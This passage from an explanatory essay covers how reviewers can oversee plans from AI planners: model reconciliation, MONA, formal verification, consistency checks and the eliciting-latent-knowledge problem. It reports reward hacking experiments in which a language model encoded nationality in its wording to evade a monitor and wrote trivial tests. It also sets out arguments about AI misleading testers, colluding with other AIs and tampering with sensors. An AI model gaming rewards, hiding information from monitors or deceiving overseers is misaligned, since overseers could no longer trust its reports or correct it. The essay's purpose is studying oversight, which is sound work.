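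Explanations can be much smaller than the total difference between the models. Chakraborti and colleagues randomly deleted parts of the human's model in standard planning problems. When the models differed in ten places, the shortest complete explanation had two or three corrections in block-stacking problems and one or two in rover problems. In a logistics domain with five differences, it had four or five. Finding the shortest explanation can be slow. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

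People explain plans in a similar way when they have to be brief. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up study, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had 22 people explain routes through a disaster site to a teammate with a faulty map. The researchers asked twelve participants to show that each route was correct and optimal, and these participants mostly corrected every difference between the maps. They asked the other ten to also use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal complete ones. In both groups, more people thought map corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient.

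This part of the study looked at how people give explanations, not whether the explanations help recipients. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites studies with map displays as showing that users understood such explanations and believed them necessary. A reviewer needs more than this, because an understandable explanation can still support a bad plan.

### What reconciliation takes for granted

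The basic method assumes that the planner knows the human's model. If the planner wrongly assumes that the engineer at the reservoir knows about the saturated ground upstream, it will leave that fact out of its explanation. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes later work on explanations that work for several possible human models. The planner can then mention the ground whenever the engineer might not know about it, though the explanation may be longer.

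The shortest explanation may also not be the most useful. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally short and that users value them differently. Alternatively, the reviewer's questions can determine what the planner explains. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a question such as "why not drain only half the reservoir?" becomes a constraint on the planning problem. The planner then solves the constrained problem, and the reviewer can compare the results. The reviewer chooses the alternative, but the comparison still relies on the planner's model.

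Reconciliation also assumes a shared vocabulary. Chakraborti and colleagues write both models in the same formal language, with named facts and actions. A planner that learned from data may have no named facts or actions, and a pattern that drives its decision may not correspond to any word the engineer uses.

One reply is to have the user supply the symbols. The engineer could name a concept such as "saturated ground" and label some situations where it applies and some where it doesn't. A program could learn to recognise the concept in the situations the planner considers, then check whether the engineer's preferred plan fails when the concept applies, so that the explanation would be in the engineer's own terms. This works only if the program recognises the concept correctly and the engineer has a word for whatever matters. An engineer without such a word would have to learn a new concept.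 Researchers have tried to teach chess grandmasters new concepts from the program AlphaZero.

A superhuman planner raises a harder problem, because the method assumes that the person can plan as well as the machine. Serious Go players know the rules, so a program and a human opponent can have identical models of the game. By the definition above, the program's best move then needs no explanation, even if no human can see why it is good. The two differ in how well they can search for a plan, and giving the human a list of corrected facts can't fix that. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest allowing for people who find only near-optimal plans, but leave this to future work.

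Agreement also does not show that a plan is safe. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning with people in mind, an explanation should lead both parties to agree that the plan is the best decision for the problem. But if the planner's model is the wrong one, the planner could "correct" the engineer's true belief that a gate has jammed. Chakraborti and colleagues let the person dispute a correction and ask for a change to the planner's model instead. This helps an engineer who is sure about the gate, but not one who defers to the planner because it is usually right.

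The shortest explanation can also omit the fact that matters most to the reviewer. Suppose the planner has data showing that people are camping below the dam, but its cost function covers only water and power. The campers don't affect which plan is optimal, so a complete explanation need not mention them. The engineer would have rejected the plan if they had known about the campers. Even an honest planner could leave this out, so this risk is separate from that of deliberately misleading explanations.

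### Changing the plan instead

In explicable planning, the planner looks for a plan that works in its own model and comes close to what the person expects, even if it costs more. The reviewer doesn't need to learn anything new. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined this approach with model reconciliation. Their planner can choose a somewhat costlier plan that needs a shorter explanation. It minimises:

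number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan

The extra cost is relative to the best plan in the planner's model, and the designer sets α. The planner must choose a plan that is optimal in the human's corrected model. Raising α shifts the planner from conforming to what the human expects towards explaining the best plan. The table shows an example with invented figures.

| Plan | Cost in the planner's model | Corrections needed | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.5 | Total at α = 3 |
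|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's best | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A compromise | 12 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 7 |
| What the engineer expects | 16 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 18 |

The planner chooses the engineer's expected plan at α = 0.1, the compromise at 0.5, and its own best plan at 3.

An obvious objection is that conforming gives up some of the advantage of a better planner. At α = 0.1, the organisation gets a plan with a cost of 16 when it could have had one with a cost of 10. The compromise partly answers this, since one correction recovers most of the loss. Explanations can also use scarce resources, so a Mars rover with little bandwidth might do better to behave as its operators expect. But the formula counts only the number of corrections, not how hard each is to absorb, and a single correction for a superhuman plan could be very hard to absorb.

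Sometimes none of the plans the person expects will work. The three-action plan for Fetch would topple the robot, so the planner has to explain the extra step. The person may also not know about a safety constraint that rules out the plan they expect.

Conforming also deprives the reviewer of feedback, because an engineer who sees only the plans they expect has no reason to suspect that their process model is wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest a gradual approach for a robot whose software update allows new manoeuvres. The robot reveals some of them and otherwise behaves as before, so the user's model catches up over time. This is a sensible way to introduce a better planner, provided the user's model can keep pace with the updates.

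### Automation that a supervisor can predict

Besides explaining individual plans, designers can make the planner easier to predict in general. Leveson's requirement that supervisors be able to learn and understand their automation is an early form of this idea. In her aviation cases, pilots couldn't predict what the autopilot would do, even though it was following its program.

In one case, an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. The autopilot had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft controls its speed only by changing pitch. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the autopilot was levelling off, which began within 200 feet of the previous target altitude. In Leveson's account, the pilot probably selected a lower altitude without knowing that he was already so close to the previous target. The aircraft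 descended too steeply, and he discovered the problem ten seconds before impact. Each pilot could see the status of only his own flight director, a guidance aid, so neither had all the information needed to tell which mode would engage.

Leveson's demands for consistent behaviour and room to experiment would help with this kind of mismatch, and so would some of her more specific design principles:

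- Show the current mode, and show when it changes.
- Avoid side effects that the operator won't expect. In a simulator study, experienced pilots didn't know that entering a new runway deleted altitude and speed limits they had already set.
- Divide critical actions into steps, with feedback after each and a way to abort before serious damage occurs.

A planner for the reservoir could follow most of these. It could display its current objective and show when a low water level causes it to switch from flood protection to saving water. It could also open one gate a little and wait for the engineer to check a gauge downstream. If the engineer gets the reading directly, they have independent feedback while they can still halt the plan.

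These principles also have drawbacks. Leveson thinks asking for fewer or simpler modes is probably unrealistic, since simplifying them often reduces precision or efficiency. She recommends removing unnecessary complexity. This is difficult for a learned planner because people may be unable to list its modes or say which are necessary. Developers could instead try to train it to be predictable.

### Rewarding what an overseer can foresee

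Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method for AI systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Other methods try to widen the spotlight, while MONA is designed to keep the agent inside it.

The method addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers would not want if they understood it. In a multi-step reward hack, at least two steps are needed together and neither is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such hacks because it credits an action with the rewards that come later. The agent learns to maximise:

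immediate reward + expected later rewards

With MONA it learns to maximise:

immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing its results. The optimisation is myopic, but the overseer considers the long term, so the agent can still learn to carry out long plans if the overseer sees the value of each step.

In Camera Dropbox, one of three test environments, an agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the blocking move with the extra reward that follows. With MONA, the agent loses 0.01 for the move, and an overseer who sees no use for it gives no approval.

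Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, when it acts, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, for instance by misleading the overseer about the current step.

### What the experiments found

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

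In the other, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, but it learned to encode nationality in its wording. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model's performance didn't change and was about as good as is possible without using nationality.

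These are small, artificial tests, and the two with language models had only two steps each. The researchers chose settings that would produce reward hacking, so the results show that MONA can prevent it but not how often reward hacking would occur elsewhere.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a version of the camera task that used a neural network. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath took these figures from data released with the original work and did not repeat the full training.

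Those MONA results relied on perfect approval, calculated from a policy already known to be good. Heath replaced it with approval from a program trained on examples to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. In the best run, the agent again never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so this result does not yet show that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer.

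### What the overseer may use

How the overseer arrives at approval makes a large difference. Farquhar and colleagues rank six methods, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
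4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment and scores the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect that predicting the step's usefulness will often be the right choice. Judging a plan is easier than devising one, so the agent can find plans the overseer would not have thought of. A stronger predictor permits more strategies but may have its own blind spots. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the coded nationality in a loan summary and predict a high reward without reporting the trick.

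An experiment with the loan task supports the warning about outcomes. The researchers had a fixed model make the loan decision from each summary and based approval of the summary on the result. The agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality, this time through the summary's tone.

This finding complicates the use of outcomes as independent feedback, because rewarding individual steps by their outcomes brings the hacks back. A reviewer can still study outcomes to improve their own process model, as long as they don't use a step's result to score it. This separation may be hard to maintain, since a reviewer who keeps learning from one planner's results may come to approve whatever tends to produce results that look good.

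### The price of staying within human foresight

MONA has the same basic drawback as explicable planning. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since no overseer could have foreseen its value. They accept this drawback because in most real tasks, unlike Go, the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. In those tasks, people may not be able to tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

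They proposed MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the early 2025 systems, which they thought posed limited risks.

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacks, and a step can be long. If a planner submits a complete plan for one approval, the whole plan is a single step, and MONA gives no protection against a plan that merely looks good. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but they acknowledge that this could be a severe restriction for strongly superhuman systems.

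MONA also does not correct an overseer who is wrong about the world. If the staff at Shell Moerdijk had trained a planner on their own approval, they would have rewarded it for adding heat, because they shared a false belief about the catalyst. The planner would have agreed with its reviewers, and the dry zones in the reactor would still have overheated.

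## The view that plans should be checked against an explicit model and stated constraints

Under this approach, people write down their beliefs as a model of the part of the world that a plan will affect, along with the constraints that any acceptable plan must meet. A plan goes ahead only if a check against the model shows that it meets the constraints. Explaining plans to reviewers and training planners to stay within what reviewers can foresee both leave the decision dependent on the reviewers' private beliefs. Neither exposes a false belief that everyone involved shares, as at Shell Moerdijk.

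Outsiders can read a written model and test it against records, which they can't do with a belief in someone's head. People can also write the constraints before the planner proposes anything, so a persuasive account of a plan can't change them. The engineer at the reservoir then has to know whether the model describes the water correctly and whether the constraints cover everything that matters, but no longer has to follow the planner's reasoning.

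### From hazards to constraints

In STPA, analysts derive the constraints from the hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must be something the designers can control. A reservoir too full to absorb a storm is therefore a hazard, but the storm itself is not.

The constraint is the inverse of the hazard, so the reservoir must keep enough room to absorb a storm. Other constraints apply once a hazard has occurred. If two aircraft come too close, for example, someone or something must detect this and prevent a collision. At this stage, the constraints don't specify a solution, because choosing one early could mean overlooking a better one.

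Engineers then divide the work of enforcing the constraints among the controllers. They use each controller's responsibilities to work out what information its process model must contain, and then what feedback it needs. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's brake computer must pulse the brakes during a skid, so its process model must show whether the aircraft is skidding. Wheel speed readings can supply that information.

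The unsafe approvals at the reservoir can be inverted in the same way. Three of the resulting constraints are:

| Constraint on approval | What the engineer must know | Feedback that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not approve a release while anyone is on the riverbank below the dam. | Whether the riverbank is clear now | A patrol or camera that reports directly to the engineer |
| If the reservoir lacks room for a forecast storm, approve a safe release early enough for it to finish before the river rises. | The room left, how long the release takes and when the river will rise | Level gauges and a separate weather service |
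| Withdraw a standing permission to keep the water low once the level reaches the drought reserve. | The current level and the size of the reserve | A level gauge with its own alarm |

The company can therefore work out what feedback the engineer needs before there is a plan to review. It may also find that the engineer is the wrong controller to enforce some constraints. For example, if the planner can open every gate within a second, a device at the gates has to enforce the limit on the flow.

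The engineer can check the first constraint by looking at the riverbank, but needs a model to predict whether a release will stay within safe limits for the next four hours.

### Checking a plan against a written model

Suppose the written model of the reservoir has a single equation:

next hour's level = this hour's level + inflow − release

The reservoir can hold 100 units of water and now contains 80. Over the next four hours, the inflow could be anything from 0 to 15 units an hour, depending on whether the storm comes. The level must stay between 30 and 100, and the release must not exceed 12 units an hour, which is all the river can carry.

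The planner proposes releasing 10 units an hour. In the wettest case, the level rises by 5 units an hour and ends at 100. In the driest, it falls to 40. The plan therefore meets every constraint in the model. Keeping the gates shut doesn't, because the level would reach 140 in the wettest case.

Unlike the earlier calculation, this check doesn't use the engineer's or the planner's estimate of the chance of a storm. But it shows only that the plan is safe in the model, not that it is worth the water it loses.

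An engineer can do this check by hand because there is one variable and two extreme cases. A larger system has far too many cases, so the planner would have to supply a certificate, a compact piece of mathematics that may be hard to find but is easy to check. For the upper limit on the water level, the certificate could be this quantity:

B = current level + 5 × hours remaining

B starts at 80 + 20 = 100. It never increases, because each hour the level rises by at most 5 and the second term falls by exactly 5. The level is never greater than B, so it never exceeds 100. A checker only has to confirm these three facts about B, however hard B was to find.

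Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, proposes leaving the search for certificates to AI while keeping the program that checks them small and trusted. Where nobody could write a certificate by hand, the AI could train a neural network to serve as one. Certificates partly solve the problem that Go posed for model reconciliation, because a person can check one without repeating the planner's search.

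### Open agency and guaranteed safe AI

Eric Drexler's open agency model divides the work of a powerful AI agent among separate systems. Some propose plans and others criticise them. People then choose among the plans, and other systems carry out limited tasks, so no single system both proposes a plan and decides to act on it.

David Dalrymple added a formal model to this idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). AI systems would help people build a model of the world that human scientists could understand, and people would state which outcomes to avoid. A plan would need a proof about its effects in the model before anyone carried it out.

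In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues described a broader family of approaches with three components:

- World model: a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- Safety specification: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- Verifier: a means of producing a certificate, open to audit, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

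This "world model" is separate from the planner's own representation, so "written model" is a clearer name here. For the reservoir, the written model is the equation and the range of inflows, the specification is the limits on level and release, and the verifier produces and checks B.

A specification can also be probabilistic. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The comparison matters at the reservoir because doing nothing could flood the town.

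The guarantee doesn't depend on the planner's honesty. A planner with a hidden goal can't get an unsafe plan through by describing it attractively, as long as the model and the specification cover the danger. It can still choose whichever passing plan best serves its own goal, including one that floods farmland if the specification doesn't mention farmland.

People therefore have to examine the specification and assumptions closely, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these as AI does more of the proving. Her programme is looking for tools that help people express knowledge they haven't written down, and that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

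### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the UK government. The programme has £59 million in funding, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

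The programme has since stopped a strand of machine-learning research, and ARIA has moved £18 million from it to tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities without specialised work.

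According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also cancelled a second round of funding for AI in physical systems, though existing projects will be completed. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. For that plan, ARIA had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which it now considers false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

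The programme now prioritises cybersecurity. By May 2026 it had allocated all its money for tools, and ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that in September it was still taking applications to build and verify security-critical components. Ammann lists water operations as a possible application area, so certified plans for something like a reservoir remain an aim.

Software is a sensible place to start because verification has already had some success there. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort needed for such proofs has risen steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI will change this.

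### Contradictions in superhuman decisions

Some checks on a superhuman system require no detailed model of the world. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for contradictions between answers that people could not judge individually. For example, Argentina's chance of getting through the World Cup group stage can't be lower than its chance of winning the tournament. If an AI model's estimates break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

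The researchers first tested chess programs, which are already superhuman. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They compared positions that should have the same rating, using 200,000 positions for the rotation and reflection check and 400,000 for each of the others. The table shows how often the ratings differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
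|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some mattered. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black made that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for positions that would cause contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

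The second domain was forecasting, where nobody yet knows the right answers. The researchers scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can move in only one direction, such as sports records, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
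| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third was law. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but granted it when the same person had a worse criminal record. Another model judged whether cases involved human rights violations. It reversed half of its findings of no violation when the researchers reworded the fact it had weighed most heavily.

The language models in the forecasting and bail tests have since been replaced by newer ones, so these rates are poor evidence about current systems. A related experiment may stay relevant for longer. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but on reworded questions they rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a planner to pass the known checks may therefore not make it more coherent in general.

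Paleka and colleagues continued this work in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Consistency can therefore help in choosing between forecasters, but a forecast can be consistent with all the others and still be wrong.

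Fluri and colleagues give the same warning about models that pass their checks. A planner that always overestimates what the river can carry would pass, and so could one that lies carefully. The checks also work less well for predictions that affect their own outcomes, which are common in planning. If the engineer rejects a plan because two of its forecasts conflict, any forecast that assumed approval no longer applies.

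### Planning through a verified program

People can also turn a written model into a program for a planner to use. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (September 2026), Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues had a language model turn written rules into programs that calculate the next state of a small simulated world. They accepted a program if it had the right form and ran without breaking conditions they had declared in advance. A second language model could also criticise the program.

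One simulated world was a software project with a backlog, bugs and technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that cause trouble later. The planner had 12 steps, and its score was the work shipped minus the bugs and half the debt. At each step it tried out actions in its model, then carried out the best one in the simulation.

| How the planner chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Looking three steps ahead with the verified program | 7.5 |
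| Looking three steps ahead with the true rules | 7.5 |
| Following a simple rule, without a model | 5.0 |
| Choosing at random | 3.8 |
| Looking two steps ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 |

The score of 0.0 may exaggerate how bad the language model's predictions were. When the software couldn't parse a reply as a state, it assumed that nothing had changed, so the score mixes false predictions with unreadable replies. Schwoebel and colleagues think their conclusion holds either way, but they had not yet separated the two. The language model was small and ran on a laptop, so slowly that the planner looked only two steps ahead. The researchers were also testing their own framework, in one small world.

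A correct program is also preferable for long plans because errors in step-by-step prediction accumulate. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step gets 20 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time. Across three simulated worlds, the verified programs correctly predicted all 24 of the 20-step sequences, while the language model predicted none of them correctly.

But the programs were correct largely because people had supplied the rules. When the language model had to infer the rules from 1,000 observed changes, its program was right on only 43% of the test cases. Two larger models did no better. In this world, debt produces bugs, and random actions rarely built up enough debt to show exactly how.

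In a test with 108 candidate sets of rules, actions chosen to distinguish between them identified the right set after 11.2 observations on average. Random actions failed to identify the right set in two of the five cases tested. This suggests that people who write a model need experiments designed to expose its errors, since years of ordinary operation may never reveal them.

Programs also became less reliable as the number of rules grew. With four interacting rules, they were right on every test case, but accuracy fell to 53% with eight rules and 15% with sixteen. When a smaller language model wrote the programs, the acceptance checks accepted all of them, though none followed the rules in every case.

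### The gap between the written model and the world

The main objection to this view is that it moves the mismatch instead of removing it. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that, even when the program in their method follows its rules exactly, people may have stated the rules wrongly or the system may misread the state of the world. In the reservoir example, suppose the survey is wrong and the river can carry only 9 units an hour, not 12. The certificate is still valid, but the approved release of 10 units an hour floods the town.

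The model may also omit a mechanism. Lowering a reservoir quickly can leave water trapped in its earth banks, which may then slide. The equation has no term for the banks, so a plan that would cause a slide can pass the check.

This problem becomes more serious with a superhuman planner. Its best plans may work through effects that people don't know about, and the check may reject them because the model omits those effects. A planner that searches hard for the best plan that passes will also tend to find plans that look good because of what the model omits, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

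*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) makes a broader case against relying on proofs. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model in enough detail. He adds that even with a good model, people could not measure the starting conditions precisely enough for strong guarantees. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time to help.

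Defenders reply that a model can be useful without being complete. It can be conservative, allowing for everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. ARIA's theory projects aim to "soundly over approximate" the systems they model, and Ammann wants the models to represent uncertainty even where nobody can put a probability on it. The range of inflows in the reservoir example covers every inflow that could occur and some that couldn't, without assigning probabilities to them.

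However, conservative assumptions can rule out every plan, even though the engineer still has to do something. If the inflow could reach 20 units an hour, the planner would have to release at least 15 to prevent an overflow, but the river can carry only 12. Allowing for a wider range of inflows also doesn't protect against a landslide that the model doesn't include.

Another reply is to use proofs only in limited domains, such as software, where designers have already written down most of the rules. This is a good answer to Dickson within those domains, as HACMS suggests, but it leaves out many of the physical and social plans that people might want a superhuman planner to make. Even in software, the specification can be wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's requirements didn't mention the false signals from its legs, so a proof that the software met those requirements would not have saved it.

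Defenders also propose monitoring the model's assumptions while the plan runs. Ammann describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and a proof that covers all three. The monitor checks whether observations fit the written model. At the reservoir, a downstream gauge could show the river rising faster than the model allows, which would give the engineer independent feedback and a reason to halt the release.

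This is the most useful of the three replies for a reviewer, because it can reveal an error that nobody anticipated. But the gauge would not detect a bank about to slide. The backup controller also needs a safe alternative, and with a storm on the way, shutting the gates could be as dangerous as leaving them open.

All three replies work best where people already understand the process. If a planner's advantage comes from knowing more than people do, someone has to add that knowledge to the written model. Ammann expects people and AI to write such models together. Several AI systems could also write versions separately and compare them. In one test by Schwoebel and colleagues, comparing 30 programs exposed every error, but they warn that this would fail if every program's author misread a rule in the same way.

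If the planner writes the parts of the model that people can't judge, the model no longer provides an independent check on its plans. The reviewer then has to decide whether to trust the planner to get those parts right.

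## The view that approval rests on trust in the planner

Some pessimists think that once a planner is far enough ahead of its reviewers, all they can do is decide whether to trust it. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues this about pivotal acts, his term for actions large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

People can't carry out such an act today, so an AI that could plan one must know something they don't. At the least, it knows that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Yudkowsky argues that people who lack that knowledge also can't work out what else the sequence would do.

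If a safe plan and a harmful one would look the same to the reviewer, reading the plan can't change the reviewer's estimate of how likely it is to be safe. That estimate then depends entirely on how likely the reviewer thinks this planner is to propose safe plans, so the reviewer's process model, their model of the world, no longer affects the decision.

Yudkowsky gives the example of showing an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study the complete design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. *Advanced agent properties*, a page on the mathematics and AI website Arbital, calls this "strong cognitive uncontainability", meaning that people don't know all the rules of a domain and so might not recognise a solution even if they were shown it in advance.

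Yudkowsky also has an objection to most of the other channels that might correct a reviewer.

| Channel | Yudkowsky's objection |
|---|---|
| The planner's behaviour in tests | A planner that understands its situation can choose behaviour that misleads the testers, including about how capable it is. |
| The planner's internals | People can't read them well enough to tell whether the planner intends harm. Training against a detector of bad intentions also favours intentions that are harder to detect. |
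| A second AI that checks the plan | If both AIs are capable enough, they could make a deal at people's expense. |
| Outcomes | The first serious failure could kill everyone, so nobody would learn from it. |

He supports these objections with arguments and analogies, not measurements. He says the difficulties could all be overcome in principle. He thinks people would solve them given a century and unlimited attempts, but he expects that they will have to succeed on the first attempt that matters.

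### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, turned part of this worry into a more precise problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery. The AI chooses its actions in three steps:

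1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge samples of predicted footage, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted footage looks good.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, and its predicted footage would look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

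But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Information like this, which the predictor uses but its output doesn't reveal, is called latent knowledge. The problem is how to train the system to report it.

A natural first attempt is to add a reporter, a part of the system that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, including obvious tampering by a weak AI, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

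### Two reporters that training can't tell apart

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

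| Case | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is plainly safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No |
| People mislabel a training example | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The AI hides the theft after training | No | None | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to match the labels. When the labels are correct, the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator, which is the honest one. When a label is wrong, the human simulator matches it and the direct translator is penalised for its correct answer. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people make systematic errors in their ratings, so a system that learns the ratings faithfully learns the errors too.

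The owner needs the reporter most in the last case, where the human simulator is useless because it repeats the owner's mistaken belief and makes it appear to have the predictor's authority.

### Better training data

Developers could look for cases where an observer would be wrong but someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to do this and find a counterexample to each:

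- A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the results. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws that an observer wouldn't think to check. But a reporter could learn to check for all hundred and still miss an attack that uses physics no human knows.
- AI assistants help people learn more about the world, so that they can label harder cases. But training a predictor may be a cheaper way to acquire some knowledge than any process that people can follow. With a similar amount of computing power, human understanding could stay behind.
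- People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so they would no longer know how to answer the question.

The researchers also considered ways to make training favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data equally well, but they found counterexamples to those too.

These results come from a method in which one researcher proposes a training strategy and another looks for any plausible case in which it would fail, even an unlikely one. The counterexamples therefore show that these strategies don't guarantee an honest reporter, but they leave open whether ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

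In 2021, the researchers hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later published *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which it presented as an informal account of work in progress. The follow-up describes a different approach, based on detecting signs that the system has reached its prediction in an unusual way. This might reveal tampering without a full translation of what the predictor knows. Matolcsi was still discussing difficulties with ARC's programme in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

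Lang and Forré's theoretical work deals with a narrower part of the problem. Their method corrects what an AI learns from mistaken ratings, but it doesn't make a planner report what it knows. EleutherAI, which also works on the problem, says in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that there is no surefire way to recover such information from a trained system. The problem appears to remain open in the general form that ARC posed.

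### A limit on systems that deserve trust

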